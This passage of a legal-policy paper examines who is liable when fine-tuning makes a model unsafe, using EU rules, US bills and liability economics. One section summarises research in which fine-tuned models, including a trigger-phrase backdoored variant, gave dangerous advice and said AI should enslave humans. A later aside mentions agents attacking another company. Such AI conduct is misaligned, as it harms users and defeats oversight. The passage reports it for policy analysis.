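The two American bills avoid this problem by using a test of what a reasonable developer would have expected. Under the U.S. Senate's AI LEAD Act, a substantial modification is a deliberate change that was "not authorized or reasonably anticipated" by the developer and that alters the product's purpose, use, function or design. The bill counts fine-tuning as part of design, so most cases would depend on the quoted phrase. Its natural meaning is that the developer neither authorised the change nor could reasonably have anticipated it. A developer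 might argue that lack of authorisation is enough. If that argument succeeded, the developer could avoid responsibility for medical fine-tuning by forbidding it in its terms.

Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, the test is whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen the change in the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks when it released or last updated the model. The bill also lists changes that never count as substantial, including routine fine-tuning and any modification that the developer knew or should have known the release would enable. The developer bears the burden of proof.

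The three texts also protect a developer that wins this argument to different degrees. Under the model bill, the firm that altered the model replaces the developer as manufacturer for that harm. Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer escapes only strict liability, and only for harm "solely caused" by the modification, so the patient could still sue it for careless design or inadequate warnings. Under Article 8(2) of the Directive, a firm becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. To avoid liability, the original manufacturer must still show that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market.

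### Asking what the model is for

Under the final text of Colorado's act sent to the governor for signature, the original developer of a tool no longer counts as a "developer" if an unaffiliated firm modifies the tool in a way that changes its intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted use. A change in the tool's behaviour alone is not enough, however large. If fine-tuning doubled a recruitment tool's bias against older applicants, the original developer would still be a developer under the act, because the tool would still rank applicants. The original developer of a scheduling tool would lose that status if a customer reconfigured the tool to rank applicants, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

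The dosing assistant is a poor example for Colorado's act because most of the act does not apply to medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees, or to most health-care providers' work with patients, and its liability rules cover only discrimination. Suppose instead that the software firm uses the same 10^21 operations to turn the model into a tool that ranks job applicants, and a rejected applicant sues for age discrimination.

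### Fine-tuning on the developer's own service

If the software firm uploads its clinical text and the retraining runs on the developer's servers, the new version stays there. The firm is far below the Commission's threshold, so it does not become a provider of the model. It may not even count as the modifier. The Commission suggests in a footnote that when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, who counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights.

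If the developer counts as the modifier, the retrained version is part of the same model under the guidelines, and the developer has to keep assessing its systemic risks. A developer with thousands of fine-tuning customers would then have to assess thousands of versions, presumably with automated tests.

The Directive is clearer. Under Article 4(5), a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer carries it out, authorises it or consents to it. A manufacturer also keeps control if it can supply updates. The developer here meets both tests. The software firm is still liable as the manufacturer of the finished assistant, but under Article 11(2) the developer cannot defend itself by showing that the defect appeared only during fine-tuning.

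The developer's best defence would be that the defect came from the software firm's design or instructions. If the firm uploaded thousands of answers with wrong doses, those would look very much like instructions. The defence would be weaker if the answers were all correct and the model became less cautious as a side effect, because the firm never asked for that change.

The developer remains responsible under both the AI LEAD Act and the model bill. Under the Act, the developer authorised the fine-tuning by selling the service. Under the bill, training on a customer's specialist data is probably "routine", though the bill does not define the word.

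But the model bill might not cover this developer. Training the base model took fewer than the bill's suggested 10^26 operations, so the bill would cover the developer only if the developer had carried out a larger training run or the model met the bill's separate definition based on capabilities. The bill also exempts models designed and deployed exclusively for one well-defined task. The developer could claim that exemption for the dosing version, but the claim should probably fail if that version can still draft a lease or write software.

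Under Colorado's act, the developer's responsibility for the recruitment tool depends on how it sold its service. If it advertised fine-tuning for recruitment, ranking applicants is not a new use and the developer can still be liable. If it sold only a general model, it can argue that the software firm changed the use. It might also claim the act's exclusion for unknowing component suppliers. That claim would be weaker after its own computers had processed thousands of CVs, although automated processing may not amount to knowledge.

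### Fine-tuning on downloaded weights

If the software firm downloads the weights and retrains them on its own computers, it is clearly the modifier. But the retraining is still 20,000 times below the Commission's threshold, so the firm does not become the model's provider. Nobody then has to test the retrained version for systemic risks under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If the law did not treat the organisation as a new provider, neither it nor the original developer would have to run safety evaluations on the resulting chatbot. The gap matters less for the dosing assistant, because the software firm will have separate duties as the provider of a high-risk system.

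Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer again remains responsible, because an open licence authorises people to modify the model. Banning medical uses in the licence would probably not change this, because the developer could reasonably anticipate that someone would build a medical product anyway.

Under the model bill, a developer that releases open weights would almost always count as the manufacturer, because it should know that releasing them allows almost any modification, including deliberate removal of the safeguards. The patient would still have to prove a defect, and one factor is how well the safeguards resist removal by fine-tuning. If no developer knows how to make safeguards that resist this, a court could find every powerful open model defective, since the bill does not treat following the state of the art as a complete defence.

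In the recruitment case, a developer that published a general model and never promoted it for hiring would probably not count as a developer under Colorado's act. The applicant could still sue the firm that built the ranking tool and the employer that used it.

### Whether an open licence is consent

Under the Directive, the developer's liability for downloaded weights depends mainly on whether an open licence means that the developer "authorises or consents to" the software firm's modification. In ordinary language it does, since under the Commission's guidelines a licence is free and open-source only if it lets anyone alter the model freely. On this reading, the developer would be liable for defects that a stranger introduced into a copy the developer could neither see nor repair.

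The recitals, which explain the Directive's purpose, give some support to a narrower reading. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to another company's component merely by making the connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it. But this passage is about adding components, not modifying the product, and an open licence gives permission rather than merely failing to prohibit. The recital's example of real consent is more helpful to developers. In it, a manufacturer agrees to let a third party provide updates for its smart home appliance, which is a much closer relationship than a developer has with everyone who downloads its model.

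The narrower reading is more persuasive. Consent matters in the Directive because it shows control, and a public licence, which is mainly a promise not to enforce copyright, gives the developer no control over what people do with their copies. The developer could publish an improved version, but replacing the weights would discard the software firm's fine-tuning, so the developer can hardly be said to be able to update the firm's copy. A court should be more willing to find consent if the developer had published a guide to fine-tuning the model for drug dosing, or had promoted the firm's assistant as part of its own range. No court has decided this yet because the Directive is too new.

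A developer could also try to settle the question in the licence. The Commission allows open licences to include narrow terms restricting uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. A ban on using the model for drug dosing might qualify, and would make it hard to argue that the developer had consented to this fine-tuning. The developer could then shift some of its responsibility by adding one sentence to the licence, much as it can through its documentation under Colorado's act.

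Developers covered by the Directive's exclusion for non-commercial open-source software are not liable under it, whether or not someone else changes their software. Under recital 15, the software firm would then be liable for a defect in the free component instead of the component's developer. A developer that publishes weights to attract customers for its paid services would probably not qualify for the exclusion, because the Directive treats even free products in a sponsorship campaign as commercial.

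A hospital that retrained downloaded weights itself could also become a manufacturer. Under recital 26, products made for a publicly funded service can count as commercial. The hospital would then be liable for a defect even if it had not been careless. It may not expect this liability when it chooses an open model to keep patient data on the premises.

| Test | Fine-tuning on the developer's service | Fine-tuning on downloaded weights |
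|---|---|---|
| Commission's guidelines | Developer keeps its duties and may count as the modifier | Developer keeps its duties for the original, and the firm does not become the model's provider |
| Product Liability Directive | Developer is liable even for defects that appear during fine-tuning | The same if the licence is consent. If not, the developer escapes by proving that the defect probably arose later |
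| AI LEAD Act | Developer can still be strictly liable | Developer can still be strictly liable |
| Model bill, if it covers the model | Developer remains the manufacturer | Developer remains the manufacturer |
| Colorado's act, for the recruitment tool | Depends on the uses the developer intended, advertised or agreed to | Developer is probably excluded unless it promoted the model for hiring |

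Even if a licence does not count as consent, the Directive does not automatically free the developer. If the model's safety training was so fragile that ordinary fine-tuning destroyed it, the patient could argue that this fragility was the defect and that it existed at release. The strength of that argument depends on what fine-tuning does to models.

### What fine-tuning does to safety behaviour

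In the 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues found evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour. They retrained models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after the retraining. GPT-4 scored the replies. The share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for a small version of Meta's Llama 2.

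Those models are now obsolete, and refusing harmful requests is different from being careful about doses. But the experiment showed that a customer with good intentions and ordinary data could make a model less safe without noticing.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and does not mention the flaws. The retrained model behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, for example by giving dangerous advice or saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

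In comparison runs, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. So the flawed code alone was not the cause, and it seems to have mattered that the assistant in the examples was acting against the user's interests. In another version, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, so a customer who tested it without that phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

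Later experiments came closer to the dosing case. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and other harmful material. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only 500 million parameters. Betley and colleagues published an extended version of their study in *Nature* in January 2026, with rates as high as 50 per cent.

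In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified a pattern of activity inside the model that was linked to the bad behaviour and could give early warning of it. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore the model's normal behaviour. A developer that hosts the retrained model can look for such a pattern and offer a repair. If the software firm has downloaded the weights, it has to do both itself.

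None of these experiments involved a drug-dosing product, and the most dramatic results came from harmful data, not the well-checked tables a competent firm would use. A firm that accidentally trained on a badly corrupted table might get results like those of the researchers who used bad medical advice, but a firm with accurate tables faces something closer to the smaller losses that Qi and colleagues measured.

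### Compute as a measure of risk

These results are strong evidence against using computing power to measure the risk of a modification. The main and comparison runs in Betley and colleagues' experiment used the same number of similar examples, and therefore about the same computing power. The model from the main run gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the models from the comparison runs gave almost none.

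The fine-tuning also took very little compute. If each of the 6,000 examples had 500 tokens, fine-tuning even a trillion-parameter model on them would take about 2×10^19 operations. That is a fiftieth of what the software firm used in the worked example and about a millionth of the Commission's threshold for that model.

The Commission could reply that its threshold determines which firms must take on expensive duties concerning systemic risk, and that a small company with 6,000 training examples could not carry them out. The threshold is also only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a small but dangerous modification as creating a new provider. This is a reasonable defence of a rule about regulatory duties, but it does not justify using the same threshold to decide who pays an injured patient.

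Hacker and Holweg accept the compute threshold but would add a check of the likely consequences. The check is based on a method engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. A firm whose changes fall below the threshold would still become a provider if the check revealed major risks. They think changes made with well-chosen industrial data would usually pass, unlike those made with hate speech.

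This is an improvement, but a firm cannot reliably do the check by reading its training data. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, a harmful and a harmless dataset contained the same insecure code and differed only in what the user had asked for. The firm has to test the retrained model. Hacker and Holweg considered requiring thorough tests after every fine-tuning, but thought this would be too great a burden for many firms. A short standard set of safety tests would cost much less, and a host can automate them, as OpenAI did when it tested its customers' fine-tuned models.

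### What a developer can foresee

A developer releasing a model today should expect some customers to weaken its safety behaviour by accident when fine-tuning it. The developer cannot predict which behaviour a particular dataset will affect, but harm normally counts as foreseeable if its general kind was. Under both American bills, a developer should therefore find it difficult to argue that the effects of ordinary fine-tuning were unforeseeable. A developer that gave up control of its model in 2024 has a better case for saying it could not have foreseen emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues first reported in February 2025.

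The Commission treats large modifications as unforeseeable for the original provider, which suggests that small ones are easier to foresee. The experiments instead support a distinction between the general danger, which is foreseeable even when the modification is small, and the exact result, which may be unpredictable whatever the modification's size.

The software firm can read the same research, so it should know that retraining may remove a useful warning, and it can test for that. If the developer could also foresee the problem, that is a reason to keep the developer responsible, but it does not excuse the firm.

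Hacker and Holweg suggest a practical way to trace a fault. If someone has kept a copy of the base model, an expert can give it the same question the nurse asked. If the base model also gets the dose wrong, the fault was probably there before the fine-tuning. If it answers correctly under standard conditions, they think it is reasonable to attribute the fault to the customisation.

The second inference is not justified, because the base model may have answered correctly and still had fragile safety training. An expert could test this by fine-tuning several comparable models on the software firm's data. If they all stopped warning about unusual doses, the data would be the likely cause. If only this developer's model did, the patient would have good evidence that a safer design was possible, which the AI LEAD Act normally requires. Betley and colleagues found such differences in their experiments,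 where the same insecure code affected some models much less than GPT-4o.

A general warning that fine-tuning may affect safety would not protect the developer in Europe. Under recital 31 of the Directive, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. With a more specific warning, for example that the model tends to stop questioning unusual doses after medical fine-tuning, the software firm would at least know what to test. If the firm ignored that warning, it should bear a larger share of the loss.

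Foreseeability should not be the only test, because developers can also foresee that criminals will remove safeguards from open models. The model bill goes too far by treating this like a firm's honest fine-tuning. Someone who deliberately removes a safeguard to hurt people should normally be responsible for the harm. The developer should share the responsibility only if releasing the weights was careless, for example because its own tests had shown that the model could help someone build a weapon. But when a software firm trains the model on accurate data for an ordinary purpose and the model loses its caution as a side effect, the developer should remain responsible, whether the retraining took 10^19 operations or 10^25.

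## How each rule affects the care taken and who gets paid

A liability rule can make an overdose less likely, ensure that someone pays when one happens, or do both. Economists who study accidents usually start by looking for the least-cost avoider, the party that can most cheaply reduce the expected harm (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability), and make that party liable. This is sensible when only one party can do anything useful, but when several can, sparing one of them weakens its reason to take care. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a human supervisor who is exposed to liability for approving an AI system's last step, while the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not.

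### One accident and two safeguards

Suppose a deployer builds a product on a developer's model, and there is a 4 per cent chance that the product will cause $100 million of harm to strangers. The developer could spend $1 million on testing and training that would cut the chance by two percentage points. The deployer could spend $500,000 on human checks that would cut it by one percentage point. The developer is rich, but the deployer has only $10 million in assets.

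Each percentage point represents $1 million of expected harm and costs either firm $0.5 million to remove, so both safeguards are worth buying. Because the cost per point is the same for both firms, there is no single least-cost avoider.

If the deployer alone is liable, a court can order it to pay $100 million, but it can lose only $10 million. Cutting the risk of an accident by one percentage point therefore saves it only $100,000 in expected losses. It will not spend $500,000 on checks that save it $100,000, or pay the developer $1 million for a safeguard that saves it $200,000. Nobody pays for either safeguard, and if the accident happens, the victims share $10 million.

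If the developer alone is liable, each percentage point of risk costs it the full $1 million. It spends $1 million on its own safeguard to avoid $2 million of expected liability. It also gains by paying $500,000 for the deployer's checks, which saves it another $1 million. It could instead require the checks as a condition of access, though the deployer would probably ask for a lower price. The chance of harm falls to 1 per cent, and the victims can recover all their losses.

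This result occurs because the deployer can't pay for all the harm. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, studied products such as guns and cars, which buyers can use to injure strangers. They proved that in a competitive market, holding only buyers liable works best if they can pay for all the harm they cause. A deployer with $100 million would buy its own safeguard and pay the developer for the other one. If buyers can't pay for all the harm, the best rule without a fault test makes them pay what they can and the manufacturer pay the rest. In the example, the deployer would pay the first $10 million and the developer the other $90 million.

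Hay and Spier assume that buyers can see how safe a product is, while manufacturers cannot see how carefully buyers use it. The first assumption is wrong for frontier models. A bank or a large hospital group may be able to afford a safer model, but it cannot inspect the training to check whether it got one. The second assumption is only partly right, because a developer that provides API access can see some of what its customers do. Both differences make the case for keeping the developer liable stronger than it is for guns and cars.

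If liability is divided into fixed shares, the firms' decision to adopt the safeguards depends on the size of those shares. Suppose both firms are liable without fault, and a court would put 30 per cent on the developer and 70 per cent on the deployer. The developer then risks $30 million and the deployer still risks only its $10 million, for a total of $40 million. Cutting the chance of an accident by one percentage point saves them $400,000 and costs $500,000, so they do nothing. If the developer's share is 60 per cent, they risk $70 million in total and both safeguards become worthwhile. The threshold is a total of $50 million, but courts set the shares after an accident, so the firms would have to guess in advance whether they were above it.

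Under negligence law, the developer buys its own safeguard because a court would find it careless if it didn't. It then has no reason to pay for the deployer's checks, since it will not be liable if the deployer skips them. The deployer would rather take a 2 per cent chance of losing $10 million, an expected loss of $200,000, than spend $500,000 on the checks.

| Rule | Safeguards the firms buy | Chance of harm | What victims can recover |
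|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer alone is liable | Neither | 4% | $10 million |
| Developer alone is liable and can see the deployer's checks | Both | 1% | $100 million |
| Developer alone is liable and cannot see the checks | Developer's only | 2% | $100 million |
| Deployer pays what it can and developer covers the rest | Both | 1% | $100 million |
| Fixed shares, 30% on the developer | Neither | 4% | $40 million |
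| Fixed shares, 60% on the developer | Both | 1% | $70 million |
| Negligence | Developer's only | 2% | $10 million |

Every row except the third assumes that the firms can see each other's precautions and bargain over them. The negligence row also assumes that victims can prove what the developer failed to do.

### What breaks the result

A deployer that is not liable can keep the developer's $500,000 without doing the checks. The developer cannot tell from API logs whether a pharmacist checked a dose before a patient received it, and with open weights it has no logs. Keeping the deployer liable up to the limit of its assets helps a little, because it will then take any precaution that costs less than $100,000 per percentage point of risk removed. This is a good reason to hold a hospital to its own duties even when the developer can afford to pay for everything.

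Bargaining can also fail. Paying for the deployer's checks leaves the developer $500,000 better off, so the developer wouldn't do it if negotiating and inspecting the checks cost $600,000. A developer with thousands of small customers can write the checks into its standard terms, but it can't visit every ward. A large customer may refuse the terms and go to a competitor. If the law makes every developer liable, the competitor has the same reason to insist on checks. However, a developer that has published its model weights for free may have no contact with the customer.

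The last limit on liability is the developer's own wealth. In the example, neither safeguard is worth buying for a developer that has less than $50 million to lose. Frontier developers have far more than that, but some of the harms people fear from their models are far larger too. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a $500 million safeguard would make it 0.1 percentage points less likely. The safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but a developer that could pay at most $100 billion would reduce its expected liability by only $100 million, so it would not buy it. For losses on this scale, liability has to be combined with a direct requirement to take the precaution.

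### When the price cancels the rule

A developer that becomes liable can charge more. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a general model and several competing firms that build on it, all of which can pay for extra safety training. In the model, if a regulator moves part of an existing liability from the firms to the provider, the firms pay higher fees, and safety spending and profits stay the same.

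This is a serious challenge to the view that moving liability up the chain must improve safety. But Tsoy's model assumes that firms always pay what they owe. In the example above, moving liability from the deployer to the developer raised the amount at stake from $10 million to $100 million, so it added liability rather than just shifting it. In Tsoy's model, added liability gives the companies more to lose from an accident, but it also reduces their profits and with them the return on safety spending. The first effect is larger if safety spending can prevent most of the harm.

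The model also shows why a market may lead developers to spend too little on safety. A developer's spending makes every deployer's product safer, but the developer negotiates with each deployer separately and recovers only part of that benefit in fees. If the $1 million safeguard protected ten products like the one in the example, it would prevent $20 million of expected harm, yet each deployer would prefer the others to pay for it. Competition, by contrast, tends to push deployers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so these results apply to everyday errors such as bad advice.

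### A safety standard that makes a product less safe

Regulators can set minimum standards as well as assign liability. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled how such standards affect the creator of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. The regulator announces the minimum level of safety each must reach, and the two companies agree how to split the revenue. The creator then does its work and the specialist adds to it. If either walks away, neither earns anything. Safer products bring in more revenue, but each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before. Both companies know all this in advance and obey the rules.

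In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of its contribution to that level. If they split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each contributes 0.25, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist alone to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, which is below the level the product already had. The creator can now contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist will do all the work to stay in business. Safety falls to 0.49, the creator's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's profit drops almost to zero.

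Safety falls only slightly in this example, but Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak standard on the specialist will backfire for any revenue split that gives both companies a share. A standard at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire. If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the creator and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not have reached this outcome through a promise alone, because the specialist would have gained by cutting back on safety at the last moment.

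In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for either the provider or the downstream firms never backfires by reducing safety, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier model's simpler costs and lack of competition between downstream firms. So a regulator should check for backfiring, though there is no proof that it will happen. Neither model gives a reason to regulate deployers alone.

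Both models concern companies that can always meet their obligations, and Laufer and colleagues do not model lawsuits. In their model, the creator and specialist bargain over revenue but cannot make binding promises about safety, whereas Hay and Spier's buyers can recognize a safer product and pay for it. Anyone who wants to rely on deployers to demand safe AI models needs to show that deployers can tell which ones are safe.

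### Where jurors put the blame

These models assume that courts assign liability correctly. When an AI system has done something wrong, jurors may want to blame the system itself, which cannot pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what happens to that blame. They recruited 199 American adults online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and gave each two of four invented cases, all involving a $100,000 loss. In one, an AI agent fixing a restaurant's website deleted the records of a shop that used the same server.

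The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it. Of the 190 who passed the reading checks for both of their cases, 69 (36 per cent) assigned some fault to the AI at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants initially assigned 10 per cent of the responsibility to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One of them then moved the AI's 15 points to the deployer. Another ended with 25 per cent for the victim, 30 for the deployer and 45 for the user. Under proportionate liability, if the user had no money, the victim would collect only the deployer's share, which is $55,000 under the first revision and $30,000 under the second.

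In 71 of the 97 answers that blamed the AI (73 per cent), some of the AI's share ended up with the victim or the user. This figure counts it as a leak whenever the deployer did not absorb the AI's whole share, which is a contestable standard because everyone's share has to rise somewhat when one party drops out. After allowing for that, there was still leakage in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent). The lower figure is safer to rely on. Those 26 answers are about 7 per cent of all the usable answers, which is still a lot of victims if real jurors behave in the same way.

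In the last stage, participants learned how their percentages of fault would translate into money. Some learned about a rule with a threshold, such as joint and several liability, which a finding of even 1 per cent fault can trigger. If jurors adjusted their findings to make a rich company pay, the threshold rules should have changed many verdicts. On average, these rules moved findings in the victim's favour by 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). For joint and several liability alone, the estimate was 0.6 points, but the interval ran from −6.4 to 7.5, so a moderate effect remains possible.

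Nguyen and colleagues conclude that American states could apply joint and several liability to careless deployers and users of generative AI without much risk that jurors would abuse it. This would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user with no money, but it would not help in the 23 answers where blame shifted to the victim alone. A law that treated the model's behaviour as the responsible company's own conduct, much as an employer is liable for an employee, would address both problems because jurors would have no leftover share of blame to assign to the user or victim.

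The experiment does not show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer, because in every case the same company had developed and deployed the system. The researchers leave that split to contracts because both parties are likely to be corporations and can negotiate. This assumption is too optimistic for a small software firm that accepted a frontier developer's terms with a click. The participants also answered alone, without the evidence, lawyers or deliberation of a real trial.

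### Nuclear power, where the supplier is not liable

Nuclear law does nearly the reverse of what supporters of developer liability want. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable to the victims of an accident even if it was not at fault. The companies that designed and built the reactor are not liable to the victims, even if a bad design caused the accident. Under this arrangement, which lawyers call channelling, the operator can recover its losses from a supplier only in narrow circumstances, such as when their contract expressly allows it. The United States reaches a similar result through insurance that covers whoever is liable.

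After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, victims claimed compensation from the operator, TEPCO. General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors, did not have to pay the victims. Nobody had to prove whether design or operation was to blame. If holding only the company at the end of the supply chain liable works for a technology this dangerous, a supporter of deployer liability may fairly ask why AI developers should be liable too.

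Channelling works tolerably well in nuclear power because other rules take the place of supplier liability. Regulators approve reactor designs, license operators and inspect plants, and the law requires operators to carry insurance or other financial security. A software firm or hospital needs no comparable licence to use a frontier model, no regulator has to approve the model's design first, and the firm may have only $10 million. A legislature could impose similar approval, licensing, inspection and insurance requirements for AI, but making deployers solely liable without them would lead to the result in the first row of the table.

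Even in nuclear power, the money for compensation can run out. TEPCO's compulsory cover was ¥120 billion, but compensation ran into trillions of yen, and the Japanese state had to provide financing. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it, but capping liability does not limit the size of an accident.

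It is also unclear whether the deployer is the counterpart of the plant operator, because a developer that provides API access runs the model itself. Kierans and colleagues add that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate, and they would apply the same principle to AI companies when others misuse their systems. A developer that releases open weights is more like a reactor supplier, though one whose design no regulator has approved. The nuclear example is therefore good evidence for having one identifiable company that can pay. For models behind an API, that company would usually be the developer.

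### Whether insurance would help

Two objections to strict liability for developers are that nobody will insure them and that insurance would make them careless. The worked example shows that the second is right when the insurer cannot verify a firm's safety checks. Suppose the law makes the deployer buy $100 million of cover. If the insurer can verify the deployer's checks, it can reduce the premium by up to $1 million for a firm that spends $500,000 on them, so the firm will spend the money. If the insurer cannot verify them, the premium is the same either way and the deployer no longer risks even its own $10 million, so it has no financial reason to make the checks. Victims receive full compensation in both cases, but the insurance makes them safer only if the insurer can verify the checks.

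*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives mixed examples from other industries. Some insurers have audited their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. Others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout thinks insurance is most likely to reduce harm when the danger is a catastrophe that markets do little to discourage, and he thinks frontier AI fits this description. But he does not expect the ordinary insurance market to reduce this harm by itself, because standard policies typically exclude catastrophic risks.

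Trout would require the few leading developers to buy insurance that covers only catastrophes but has high limits, preferably from a specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members of a mutual would share the cost of one another's disasters, which would give them a reason to monitor one another. He would not let a developer rely solely on an insurer it owns, because the company would then still bear all the risk. He also finds that mandatory insurance works best when the law puts all liability on one party, as nuclear law does. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in this conclusion, though he discloses it and gives the critics' examples at length.

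Insurers will find frontier AI hard to price whoever is liable, but a developer can at least show them its test results and incident reports, which a small deployer does not have. So the difficulty of insuring AI is a poor reason to move liability from developers to deployers. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests pooled funds as a complement to fault-based claims for harms where nobody can establish who contributed what. The American vaccine fund makes about 60 per cent of its awards through settlements, with no finding that a vaccine caused the injury. Such a fund is good at paying people, but it gives careless companies no reason to improve unless it charges them more.

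### Whether liability would slow innovation

Making developers liable would stop some products. In the worked example, the two firms face $2.5 million in costs when the developer is liable, made up of $1.5 million for safeguards and $1 million in expected compensation. When the deployer alone is liable, they face $400,000. A product that earns them $2 million would therefore go ahead only under deployer liability. It would impose $4 million of expected harm on strangers, so society would be better off without it unless it brings the public large benefits that nobody pays for. Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability for misuse rests on such benefits.

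Liability can also drive away harmless customers while dangerous ones stay. Hay and Spier give the example of a product that costs $10 to make. Out of every 100 buyers, 99 are harmless and value it at $12.99. The other values it at $310.01, causes $300 of harm and cannot pay for it. If a rule makes the manufacturer cover that harm so that the price reflects it, the manufacturer must charge everyone $13, and the 99 harmless buyers leave. The price then rises to $310, only the dangerous buyer remains, and almost all of the product's value is lost.

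The example depends on the manufacturer being unable to tell its customers apart. A developer that offers API access can often tell its customers apart, and can charge the risky ones more or ask them for proof of insurance. The objection is much stronger for open models.

Medicine offers some evidence on how far liability deters useful products. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied the period after the Teflon implant cases, when material suppliers suddenly faced a greater risk of being sued. Patenting of medical implants fell considerably, although the suppliers' own patenting of new plastics did not. The threat of lawsuits against suppliers had reduced innovation further down the supply chain. But implants were a tiny market for a company like DuPont, which could give it up at little cost. A frontier developer would be much slower to abandon medicine or banking if it earned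 a large part of its income there.

Broader evidence is less discouraging. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that American manufacturers with higher liability costs generally did more research on new products, except where those costs were very high. None of this research concerns AI, and a frontier developer's liability costs could be much larger than a manufacturer's. Still, it suggests that the size of those costs matters more than whether developers are liable at all. A developer can estimate and reduce the cost of being liable for its own tests and for known faults in its model, but it cannot easily do so if it is liable for everything its customers build.

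## Testing the candidate duties one by one

Any law that keeps safety duties with the developer has to say which ones. There are nine main candidates: testing for dangerous capabilities, training and testing for alignment, securing the weights, building safeguards against misuse, monitoring across accounts, screening fine-tuning jobs, warning deployers, updating or withdrawing a model, and reporting incidents. Four questions help to sort them:

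1. Can only the developer perform the duty?
2. Does failure hurt people outside the contract?
3. Can others verify that the developer has performed it?
4. Would sharing the duty leave it undone?

If only the developer can do something, making a customer responsible for it achieves nothing. Harm to outsiders matters because two firms may bargain over their own losses but not over those of a third party, such as a patient. Verification affects how precise the duty can be, since a court can enforce a duty to run a particular test but not one to reach a result that nobody can measure. If sharing the duty would leave the work undone, one party has to hold it. Otherwise, several parties can each owe it in full.

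A duty can stay with the developer without a clear yes to all four, and deployers still have duties of their own.

### What the law already requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of any general-purpose model to document the model, including its test results, and to tell firms that build on it what it can and cannot do. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

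A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Act contains little about malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures against it.

The Code also covers responsibility inside the developer's company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. Those people must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Clear roles matter because a warning can get lost between teams as easily as between firms, as may have happened at OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

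California and New York have very similar laws. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put most of the duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they test for catastrophic capabilities, reduce the risks, use outside assessors and secure unreleased weights. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a model, and send state officials regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

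Neither law sets a minimum standard for the tests. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, so one patient's overdose would not qualify.

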